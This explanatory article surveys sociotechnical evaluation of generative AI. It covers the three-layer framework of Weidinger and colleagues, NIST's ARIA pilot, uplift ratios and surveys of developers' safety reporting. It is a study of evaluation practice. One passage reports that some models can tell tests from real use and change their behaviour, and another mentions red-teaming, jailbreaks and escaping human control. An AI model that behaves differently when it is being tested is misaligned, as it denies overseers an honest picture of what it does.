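# Evaluating AI beyond the model: how people use it and what it does to society

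## Why testing a model alone does not settle whether it is safe

AI safety evaluation measures how an AI system behaves, or what it does to people, to judge the harm it could cause. AI companies test their systems before release, and government institutes and academic researchers run their own tests. Most of these tests are run on the AI by itself. A tester sends it questions or requests and scores the answers, without involving the people who would ordinarily use the product.

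Sociotechnical evaluation treats an AI and the people and organisations around it as one system whose safety depends on both. Evaluators who follow this approach still test the AI, but they also study how it affects the people who use it and how its spread affects institutions, markets and public life. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), sets out three layers of evaluation for AI that produces text, images or sound. It describes tests of the AI alone as "critical, but insufficient". Such a test can reveal that an AI tends to produce false statements, for example, but whether they mislead anyone depends on who reads them, why, and in what circumstances.

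### Models, systems and products

A trained model consists of an architecture, the mathematical structure that turns an input into an output, and parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable. It needs at least an interface for inputs and outputs, and it often has filters, standing instructions and a search tool. A product in use is a system that particular people are using for their own purposes. In early 2023 GPT-3.5 was a model, and ChatGPT was the system OpenAI had built around it. A teenager asking ChatGPT for a crash diet at midnight was an example of the product in use. Researchers use the term "deployment context" for who uses a system, for what purpose, through what product and in what setting.

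In practice, the line between model and system is less clear. The previous paragraph uses the definitions from *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, for which Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found that most official definitions go back to OECD texts that left the boundary vague. Under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, but Weidinger and colleagues already count a trained model as a system when it is ready to go into a product.

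Courts and regulators have had to deal with the difference between a model and the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe how a Chinese court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added drew out the obscene replies. In Italy in 2023, the problem lay in the model itself. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures for users. The disclosures changed the system, but the personal data may well have remained in the model.

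### What the usual tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Because every model is tested on the same items, a benchmark is good for comparing models and for tracking one model over time. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and keep adapting their requests until the model produces something its developer wanted to prevent. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users would run into it.

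Capability evaluation means any test, run without ordinary users, of what a model or its components can do or tend to output. It includes searching the training data for private information and checking whether a filter blocks harmless material about some groups more than others.

Weidinger and colleagues break a directed test into four steps: evaluators choose a target, such as a particular risk, turn it into something they can observe, measure that, and judge the result against a standard of what is safe enough. When they observe an output, a scorer has to be able to apply the standard without knowing who will receive the output. This works for arithmetic, because a sum is right or wrong whoever asked for it, but for many safety questions it leaves out most of what determines whether an output is safe.

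The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, describes an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky an AI will be in the real world. The report adds that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A good score may therefore not accurately describe even the model itself.

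### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that could cause harm. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is for particular people. A bottle of bleach is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as on a nursery floor, but the risk to children is much higher on the floor.

Answers from a chatbot work the same way. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take for a headache, and the chatbot gives the standard advice for 500-milligram tablets: one or two at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. This is a good answer for a healthy adult. Another person, who has the flu, asks the same question. He is also drinking a cold remedy four times a day and has not noticed that each sachet contains 1,000 milligrams of the same drug. If he also takes eight tablets, he will swallow 8,000 milligrams in a day, double the safe maximum and enough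 to endanger his liver.

Suppose a million people a month ask a model the same medical question, and the answer is correct for most of them but dangerous for anyone already taking a certain remedy. If one in 200 of them takes that remedy, the answer reaches 5,000 people a month for whom it is dangerous; if one in 20 does, it reaches 50,000. A benchmark of medical questions would mark the answer correct and give the model the same score in both cases. Testing the model alone cannot show how many of its users take the remedy.

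A better answer would warn about cold remedies, and a benchmark could reward models for including the warning. That would be an improvement, which is why nobody in this debate proposes to stop testing models. But the warning works only if the man reads that far and thinks to check the sachet, and researchers can learn how often people do that only by observing them.

### Where the sociotechnical view comes from

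The idea that people and equipment form one system is much older than generative AI and comes from British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for cheap ways to raise productivity in the newly nationalised industry, where output was not keeping pace with mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls how Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found small groups on a new seam running their own work, swapping roles and shifts, and having few accidents. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanisation had come with one task per man and close supervision.

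*Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (Trist and Bamforth, 1951) is the study of the conventional mechanised method from which the approach grew. Better numbers came later from the Durham coalfield, where researchers compared two coal faces that had matching conditions, equipment and personnel but organised the work differently. On the face where groups of 40 to 50 men shared out the jobs themselves, output was 25% higher, and accidents, sickness and absenteeism were half as common. This is a single comparison, reported by Trist, who championed the idea, though he says the National Coal Board did not dispute the results. If the figures are even roughly right, an inspector who examined only the machinery would have judged both faces equally safe, although one had twice as many accidents as the other.

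Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a related argument about the design of aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) objected to explaining every accident as a chain of events that begins with a broken part or a human mistake. In complex systems, especially software-controlled ones, an accident can happen even when every part does exactly what its designers specified.

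Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a spurious signal. Engineers knew the legs would do this, and it was not a fault. But the software was required to treat such a signal as a sign of touchdown, so it shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air, and the craft crashed. Testing the legs and the software separately would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in how the two worked together.

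Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, uses cases like this to distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over time and under given conditions, and engineers can measure it for a valve on a workbench. Safety is the absence of accidents, and Leveson considers it an emergent property, meaning that it exists only at the level of the whole system. On this view, calling a valve safe is meaningless without mentioning the plant it is in. She gives the example of a gun that fires equally reliably everywhere, but may be perfectly safe when fired in an empty desert and is not safe when fired in a crowded shopping mall.

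People are parts of such systems too. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, wanted to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart labelled it "R", so the captain typed R into the flight computer, which used that letter for a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations, among them a rushed crew, a display that did not reveal the mix-up, thin training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. Each fits the facts, and she thinks that preventing the next crash requires taking all of them into account. A person is in much the same position as that captain when they type a reasonable question into a machine and get a response that is correct by the machine's own rules but wrong for the situation.

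Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, criticised research on fair machine learning, which tries to build algorithms that do not disadvantage, for example, one racial group. Computer scientists learn to treat a program as a black box that its inputs and outputs fully describe. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness can't be judged this way, because it is a property of the courts and employers that use the tools, not of the tools themselves. They call the mistake an abstraction error.

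The main example is the risk score that many American courts use before trial. A program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge sees the estimate as a recommendation. The developers may guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure if the court uses certain thresholds. But judges do not follow the scores consistently, so the disparity in the court's decisions can exceed that figure even when the tool's recommendations stay within it. If a tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, its recommendations have no disparity. But if a judge accepts every recommendation for one group and half of them for the other, 20 people in the first group go to jail and 10 in the second.

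Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. They name four more:

- The portability trap is the reuse of a tool in a social setting that its designers did not have in mind.
- The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness.
- The ripple effect trap is the failure to foresee how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it.
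- The solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best remedy may involve no technology at all.

Weidinger and colleagues build explicitly on both Leveson and Selbst, but the engineering approach does not fully fit general-purpose AI. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that engineers traditionally judge a product in a known context of use, which for a self-driving car means road layouts, speed limits and weather. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot say in advance where it will be used. This makes context harder to study and also gives them a reason to look for dangers that would arise in any context.

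### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, one cannot ask whether an AI is safe without specifying a setting. They focus mainly on misuse, and their leading example is phishing, in which fraudulent emails lure people to a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary. The linked web page or the attachment makes it an attack, and the attacker does not need to show either to the model. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

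The argument would hold even if users could no longer get round a model's training with the tricks known as jailbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong where attacks reach their targets, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They say the argument is weaker for other failures, such as bias, and accept that testing the model makes sense where people rely on flawed legal or medical advice. They also accept that some content is harmful however it is used, most clearly sexual images of children.

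Cullen O'Keefe replied a few weeks later in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with much of this but rejected the blanket claim that safety is not a model property. He thinks some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others belong to the system or the deployment context, so the task is to choose well between them.

A harder objection concerns abilities more than remedies. McDermid and colleagues mention two that developers of the most advanced models look for, escaping human control and explaining how to make bombs. Few settings make either of them harmless. A company that releases a model to hundreds of millions of people also can't choose between Leveson's desert and her shopping mall, because people will use the model in both. If an ability could kill thousands when one user in ten million exploits it, the good behaviour of everyone else matters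 little, and testing the model is the earliest chance to discover the ability. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for such tests. They want red teams to give early warning of new abilities, such as automating a whole cyberattack from choosing the victim to hiding the traces, instead of asking whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes.

People still disagree about how much a model itself can contribute to a catastrophe, and this disagreement carries over into the argument about extreme risks. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that information on biological weapons was already online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, keeping cell cultures alive and spreading the agent. That was a factual claim about the models of early 2024. The more laboratory work a model can coach a beginner through, the less protection the obstacles outside the model provide, and the closer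 the danger comes to being a property of the model itself.

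## The three layers of evaluation and how they fit together

Even critics of model-only testing see some use for it, so evaluators have to divide the work between tests of the model and studies of its surroundings. Weidinger and colleagues propose three layers of evaluation. Evaluators examine the AI and its technical parts at the capability layer, the people using it at the human interaction layer, and the society, economy and natural environment around them at the systemic impact layer. Each layer takes in more of the context than the one before.

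### What evaluators examine at each layer

Besides benchmarks and red-teaming, capability evaluation includes paying people to judge outputs against written criteria, such as whether an image is violent, and measuring the energy a model uses to produce an answer. These tests can show before release that a model makes factual errors, works worse in some languages than others or can supply dangerous instructions, but they can't show what people will do with the outputs.

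Some tests also fail to measure what they are meant to. Weidinger and colleagues mention a test for harmful stereotypes that counted the harmless pairing of "Norwegian" with "salmon". They add that frequent use makes a test less useful because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once developers aim at it. They therefore want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from the companies whose models they test.

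At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people. They examine whether a product works for its users, whether it works equally well for different groups, how it affects people's beliefs and feelings, and how well people perform with its help. In a behavioural experiment, researchers control what each participant sees, so they can say what caused a change, though they may learn little about ordinary life from a contrived task. In user research, they watch and interview people using one particular application, and the findings often hold only for that application.

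Researchers can also study records of real use without intervening, which Weidinger and colleagues call passive monitoring. For example, records of people who practised the board game Go with an AI teacher showed changes in their skill and style that lasted beyond the sessions. Monitoring shows what people do, but it rarely establishes why they do it.

Studies of individual users can miss effects that matter across a population. Suppose a chatbot leads one user in a thousand to put off medical care they need. An experiment with 500 participants would be unlikely to detect this, but among 100 million users it would affect 100,000 people.

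Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects like this, and for effects on things no single user owns, such as a labour market, public knowledge or the river that cools a data centre. Researchers can release an AI to a few organisations and watch closely. Ethnographers who closely observed a police force using a non-generative AI found that the tool had amplified unfair discrimination there. Economists can track indicators such as employment as people adopt a technology, or forecast its effects by comparing what AI can do with the tasks in each job.

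All of this evidence is less certain than a benchmark score. A firm's gains in a pilot may vanish once all its competitors have the same tool. Employment changes for many reasons at once, so AI's effect is difficult to isolate. A forecast that AI can do half the tasks in a job does not show whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

### Why the layers are not a sequence

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the layers need not be evaluated in order, from the model to society, and that no one kind of evidence outweighs the others. Before a product exists, one team can search its training data while another runs experiments on why people trust machines and economists study how a comparable older technology affected jobs.

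The boundaries between the layers are also gradual. Red-teaming is normally a capability method, but if researchers also record how many attempts a tester needed and how hard the work was, they measure how much difficulty a malicious user would face, which is a finding about a person using the AI. The energy a model uses per answer is also a capability measure, and estimating environmental damage from it requires facts about the local electricity grid and water supply.

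Society also affects the model. Companies use annotators' ratings to adjust a model's behaviour, so their opinions and backgrounds shape the answers everyone else receives. A finding at one layer can be an early sign of trouble at another. If a product works badly for speakers of one dialect, researchers have a reason to check whether that group is losing out more widely.

### Misinformation at each layer

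Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often an AI produces falsehoods. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, measures the rate of false answers to a set of open-ended questions, which a model may answer with falsehoods it learned by imitating human writing.

At the human interaction layer, researchers measure what people believe, because whether an output is true doesn't settle whether it misleads. Nobody is likely to believe a video of a cat scuba diving, but a genuine photograph with a false caption can fool a lot of people. Weidinger and colleagues cite survey experiments by Goldstein and others on political propaganda written by AI. Suppose that 20% of people who have read nothing agree with a false claim, compared with 35% of people randomly assigned to read an AI-written article supporting it. The article has then persuaded about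 15 people in every 100.

Researchers can test remedies in the same way, and some have unintended effects. When a platform labels some false posts, readers may judge the unlabelled ones to be more accurate than they would have without the labels, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. A test of how accurately the labelling software spots falsehoods would not detect this effect.

At the systemic layer, evaluators want to know how much false content reaches the public and how it affects trust in the news. Before generative AI became popular, Allen and others measured how much fake news Americans consumed, using nationally representative samples of what people saw on television, computers and phones. Weidinger and colleagues suggest extending this to AI-generated content. Researchers who repeated the measurement every year could see whether such content was becoming a larger share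 of what people see. But they would struggle to trace the content to a particular model, and a rise in an election year might be due more to the election than to AI.

### Other ways to divide the work

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, use two parts instead of three. They developed the scheme in workshops with experts from industry, academia, civil society and government. One part is the base system, an AI that does not yet have a particular application. It has seven categories:

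- bias and stereotypes
- cultural values and sensitive content
- unequal performance
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content

The other part, people and society, covers trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Solaiman and colleagues link every base-system category to at least one of these. They think tests without context give only narrow insight but are still useful for finding patterns that would be unacceptable anywhere.

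This scheme has no separate category for the individual user. It puts overreliance on AI, which Weidinger and colleagues would study at the human interaction layer, under people and society, next to trust in the media. That makes it less useful for designing experiments, but it covers more of how companies make AI. For instance, Solaiman and colleagues would have evaluators document whether workers who review violent or abusive material get regular breaks and trauma support. Weidinger and colleagues mention harm to annotators only briefly, and no test of a finished model would reveal it.

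The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the same products in three ways in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST cites Weidinger and colleagues in its plan for the pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. In model testing, evaluators sent preset prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people used the applications roughly as they would in ordinary life and then filled in a questionnaire.

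The tasks were deliberately harmless: learning about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal around dietary needs, and planning a trip. In the full report, NIST (2025) explains that a spoiler stands in for private or dangerous information, and that an impossible travel route, such as a drive from San Diego to Honolulu, stands in for any falsehood an AI states confidently. These substitutes let researchers involve the public without putting anyone at risk. But it is far from clear that an application that withholds a plot twist would also withhold instructions for making a weapon.

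ARIA's model testing and red-teaming correspond roughly to the capability layer, and its field testing to the human interaction layer. The two overlap somewhat because NIST also had red-teamers report how many attacks they tried and how much effort success took. Nothing in the pilot corresponds to the systemic layer. NIST says in its *ARIA Program Overview* that it did not design the programme for oversight or certification.

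A full programme like ARIA still leaves open how to design a single study of users. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) address this in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. The first version of the paper, *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024), sets out a three-stage procedure. Evaluators first name the harm and decide which aspect of the risk they mean. Absolute risk is the harm that comes from using the model. Marginal risk is the extra harm compared with existing alternatives, such as a search engine or a human adviser. Residual risk is what remains after safeguards. Evaluators need to settle this early because it determines the comparison. A study of marginal risk, for example, needs a group who use the alternative.

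Next they describe the context of use, including who the users are, what they are trying to do and whether the AI is advising them, working alongside them or just chatting. Finally they choose what to measure. Their example is a study of overreliance in hiring, in which some people choose between candidates alone and others get a chatbot's advice. The researchers would measure how far the advice moved each decision. Suppose a manager rates a candidate 40 out of 100, sees that the chatbot's score is 80, and settles on 70. The manager has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. A high weight is good when the advice is right and worrying when it is wrong, so the study needs to include both cases.

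Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluating the human interaction layer always requires human participants, and in 2023 they thought simulated participants were too immature to rely on. Ibrahim and colleagues later defined interactive evaluation differently, counting a test as interactive if it follows a conversation over many turns or measures effects on users over time. An automated test in which a language model simulates the user can therefore qualify, while a study in which people rate single answers does not. Conversation length matters because some harms build up from replies that each look harmless, and others appear only after several turns.

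The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Ibrahim and colleagues accept that only measuring people can establish an effect on people. Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot becomes more flattering over 20 turns, but not whether the flattery makes anyone lonely. Once experiments with people link a pattern of behaviour to a harm, however, researchers can look for that pattern with cheap automated tests. Human studies then improve capability tests, another case of evidence passing between layers.

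Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, focus on one quantity, which they call harmful capability uplift: how much more harm a person could do with a model than with conventional tools. They propose comparing at least three conditions. People work alone with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI works alone, and people work with the AI. The uplift ratio is

U = HAI / H

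where HAI is the performance of people with the AI and H is the performance of people alone. A second ratio, for synergy, divides HAI by whichever is higher, the score of people alone or of the AI alone.

Suppose people alone score 20 on a task, the AI alone scores 60, and people with the AI score 50. The uplift is 50/20, or 2.5, so these people do far better with the AI than without it. The synergy is 50/60, or about 0.83, so they would have done better still by handing the task over to the AI. A study without the AI-only condition would have missed this, and a benchmark would have shown only the 60. Testing all three conditions on the same task covers both the capability and human interaction layers.

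If H is zero, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given someone a new ability. But the ratio doesn't show how many successes the AI adds. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 5% gives the same ratio as a rise from 10% to 50%, although the second adds ten times as many successes. A rise from 50% to 90% adds as many as the rise from 10% to 50%, but gives a ratio of only 1.8. The ratio also leaves out how many people would attempt the task. It makes sense to report it alongside the underlying scores, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and not as a measure of risk by itself.

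Nobody would run an experiment in which volunteers make a real weapon, so researchers have to use safe substitute tasks and show that they predict performance on the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring how similar tasks are and checking the predictions on tasks that are safe to test. They also want to forecast the uplift of new models from benchmark scores, because a trial can take months and companies release models much faster than that. Both ideas need many good trials to learn from, but the public ones so far are few, mostly in biology, and hard to compare.

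### When results disagree

Weidinger and colleagues write that integrating the results from all layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they give no rule for doing so. A rule matters because the layers can rank the same systems differently. Suppose that in every 1,000 answers, a chatbot called Alder gives 100 false ones, most of them silly, and users believe 10 of them. Another chatbot, Birch, gives only 40 false answers, but they sound plausible and users believe 20. Birch does better on the benchmark but misleads people more often. If Alder has ten times as many users, who ask questions at the same rate, it produces five times as many false beliefs across the country.

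Averaging these results would be a mistake, because different decisions depend on different ones. A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils should care most about how often each one misleads a user, which favours Alder. A regulator with time to investigate only one company might reasonably start with Alder's, because Alder affects more people. A developer trying to improve Birch needs to know that its falsehoods are rare but convincing.

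ARIA produces a single score, NIST's Contextual Robustness Index. It runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. Researchers calculate it with a measurement tree, which combines many small signals step by step and lets them inspect the score at every branch. *Branching Out* (2025) describes the method. NIST published three examples and warns that scores for different applications and tasks are not comparable.

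| Application and task | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three scores beside it. The red-teaming and field testing scores each match the average of two other scores, one from trained annotators and one from the testers. The scores are therefore consistent with averaging at one branch and taking the maximum at the next.

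Taking the maximum is cautious because a good result in one kind of test cannot cancel out a bad result in another, but it also lets a single unusual test set the whole score. The meal planner did worst on the preset prompts, which included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs as raw as possible and another on behalf of someone with coeliac disease. Field testers asked about their own dietary needs. The preset prompts may have exposed a danger that would rarely arise in ordinary use, or they may just have been harder. The average of the three scores would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30, and which to use depends on how much weight a rare but serious failure deserves.

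Testers and annotators disagreed too. In field tests of the television application, the testers' answers gave a risk score of 5.00 and the annotators' labels gave 3.58. For the meal planner, the testers' score was lower, at 2.03 compared with 3.56 from annotators. Either group could be missing something, since someone planning dinner may overlook an unsafe ingredient, and an annotator may not know which plot detail ruined the series for a viewer. Averaging the two scores hides the difference that a developer would want to investigate.

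### What evaluators can know before release

Weidinger and colleagues qualify the claim that evaluators can work on all three layers at any time. They write that people can anticipate harms to society before release but can measure them only once an AI has spread. Before release, evaluators of the systemic layer therefore rely on forecasts, pilots and comparisons with older technologies. These are useful, but they are much weaker evidence than a capability test, which can examine the model that a company is about to release.

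The difficulty is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, and hard to change later, when they are easier to see. Weidinger and colleagues think the dilemma is less severe for software because a company can update it after release. This is true of a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but much less so of a model whose parameters the company has published, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

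Some effects stay hidden even after release. Solaiman and colleagues note that governments and companies may secretly use generative AI for surveillance or weapons, and can offer only a rough count of devices sold or systems deployed as a measure. Other effects take so long to establish that people have already built habits around the product by the time the evidence arrives. Weidinger and colleagues cite the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected for years before there was good evidence.

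### Choosing what to measure

Data alone cannot determine which harms to test for or what result is safe enough. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the same rate of factual errors might be tolerable in a tool for writing fiction but unacceptable in one that delivers news. Choosing categories also requires judgment. To check whether an AI treats racial groups equally, evaluators have to sort people into groups, which can misrepresent how race works in people's lives or expose them to surveillance.

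Technical decisions also involve value judgments. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in this field missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, for example an uplift ratio of 5. A trial sized to detect that effect could easily miss a doubling, which might not matter for writing spam but would matter a great deal for causing an epidemic.

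Weidinger and colleagues want expert groups, democratic institutions or fair public deliberation to set the thresholds. They give AI developers the main responsibility for evaluating capability and application developers the main responsibility for evaluating human interaction, and think governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies hold the fullest records of how people use AI and have commercial and privacy reasons not to share them. The outside groups therefore often lack some of the data they would need to measure effects on society.

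## What existing safety evaluations measure

Weidinger and colleagues, who proposed the three layers, also counted how many published evaluations belonged to each. According to *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a post by Weidinger and Isaac (2023) on Google DeepMind's website, 85.6% of the evaluations tested the AI alone, 9.1% studied people using it, and 5.3% studied its effects on wider systems.

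Those figures describe the field in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Nobody seems to have repeated the count by layer since then. Later surveys sorted evaluations in other ways, so readers have to piece together the current state of the field from them.

### The DeepMind count

For the 2023 count, the team and its reviewers listed every evaluation they knew of up to 10 October that year. Each entry had to be either a set of inputs with a metric, such as a benchmark, or the use of a method, such as red-teaming a particular product or running a study of its users. Someone also had to have published results from applying it to a generative AI.

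*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) is a more systematic version by mostly the same team. They searched academic databases and the websites of policy organisations, combining the names of harms with the names of well-known models. They also read developers' system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through, and invited other researchers to submit evaluations through an online form. They kept work published in English between 1 January 2018 and 15 December 2023, which left more than 200 evaluations.

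This version shows the layers in a chart and does not update the percentages, but the conclusion is the same. Studies of users and of society were rare overall, though less rare for harms to people's autonomy, the economy and the environment.

Evaluations in the capability layer covered a narrow range, despite their large share of the total. Of the 200 or so evaluations, 95 dealt with harmful portrayals of groups and with abusive content, and 21 of those measured bias by checking whether a model linked certain jobs with men or women. Rauh and colleagues trace part of this to two benchmarks, Winogender and WinoBias, which researchers had built for the specific task of working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Developers then reused them as general tests of social bias, and later teams copied the idea for images. Other kinds of bias, such as age, religion or disability bias,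 got much less attention. Only four of all the evaluations tested audio, and none tested video.

Rauh and colleagues suggest several reasons for the focus on the model. Companies published many of the evaluations when launching a model, mainly to show what it could do. AI researchers also tend to prefer automated benchmarks, which they know well. Outsiders could send questions to a commercial model and score the answers, but could not inspect its training data or filters.

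### What later surveys found

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 count is *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 373 studies, but it groups them by themes such as whether benchmarks are valid and whether AI models make reliable judges. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment of leading AI companies as "predominantly model-centric capability evaluation". This agrees with the 2023 count, but it is a judgement based on published work and the writers' experience.

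The largest newer survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examines what developers disclose. It compares 186 reports that developers published when they released a model with sources that appeared after release. The first version of the paper included 183 of these later sources, and the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) included 248. Of the 248, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and the other 20 contained developers' results for both their own models and other companies'.

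They scored each source on the seven base-system categories that Solaiman and colleagues proposed, which include bias, privacy and environmental costs. A source got 0 if it reported no evaluation and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. In the first version of the paper, developers' reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62.

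The difference is real, but part of it comes from how Reuel and colleagues selected their sources. They searched for third-party work by topic and, apart from leaderboards, kept mainly peer-reviewed papers. A paper found by searching for evaluations of bias will nearly always contain a detailed one. They included a developer's report whatever it covered, and scored it 0 for every category it left out. The comparison shows that detailed public evidence on these topics comes mostly from outsiders, but not that a typical outside evaluator is nearly four times as thorough as a typical developer.

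Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting had declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. Their average scores for models released in the third quarter of each year were:

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Q3 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
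| 2023 Q3 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2024 Q3 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 2025 Q3 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.66 |

The evidence of decline is stronger for environmental costs than for bias. The bias score fell a long way, then rose in the last quarter of the study to its highest level since early 2023. The quarterly averages also depend on which companies released models, and the earliest quarters contain only a few.

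Comparing models from the same company avoids some of this problem. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but no more than 1 for any release from Llama 3 to Llama 4. It did score 3 on environmental costs for Llama 4. Google scored 0 on environmental costs for every main Gemini release from 1.0 to 2.5, but 1 or 2 for Gemma 1, 2 and 3, its smaller models with published parameters.

Another ICML 2026 paper, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, found that 68% of 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Most of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The paper could only trace links that evaluators and funders had disclosed, so there may be others.

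The 68% figure shows how much of the published evidence about a model comes from the company selling it. It doesn't measure how many evaluations left users out, because a company's own trial with thousands of users would count as internal and an outside institute's benchmark would count as external.

Outside evaluators may be gaining more access to AI companies. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), they have usually worked only where a company invited or paid them, but in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. There are already disagreements over what these evaluators may publish. Access to models before release makes it easier for them to test the models but does not help them study the models' effects on the public.

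### Long safety reports with short sections on society

These findings seem to conflict with how much developers now publish. *Silent Updates* (2026), a review of nine AI providers, found that seven published quantitative safety metrics and six documented substantial new testing when they made a major release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long.

Both findings can be true because the surveys measured different things. *Silent Updates* would count a table showing how often a model refuses dangerous requests as a quantitative safety metric, but Reuel and colleagues looked at bias, privacy, costs and labour. They left out joint reports with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because those covered subjects like biosecurity. A developer could therefore publish hundreds of pages on weapons and hacking and still score close to zero in Reuel and colleagues'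 survey. Anthropic's release reports, for example, averaged 0 for both environmental costs and moderation labour.

*Silent Updates* raises a different worry, that the public cannot tell whether the model a company tested is the one people are using. Some providers offer a general model name that always points to the latest stable version. An app that uses such a name may switch to a newer model without its developer changing anything, and the published test results may then describe the old one.

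*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but how people use their models after release and what effects this has are among the topics they disclose least about. Stanford University (2025), in its summary of the index, noted that ten companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Researchers need records of use and its effects to study users and society, so the lack of disclosure is the best sign that the imbalance of 2023 has persisted.

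### Reasons developers gave

In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed a small group of people involved in developing or evaluating models at for-profit and non-profit organisations. The interviewees were anonymous, which probably made them franker. They were explaining gaps in reporting on the seven categories, but some of their reasons could also apply to the shortage of user studies.

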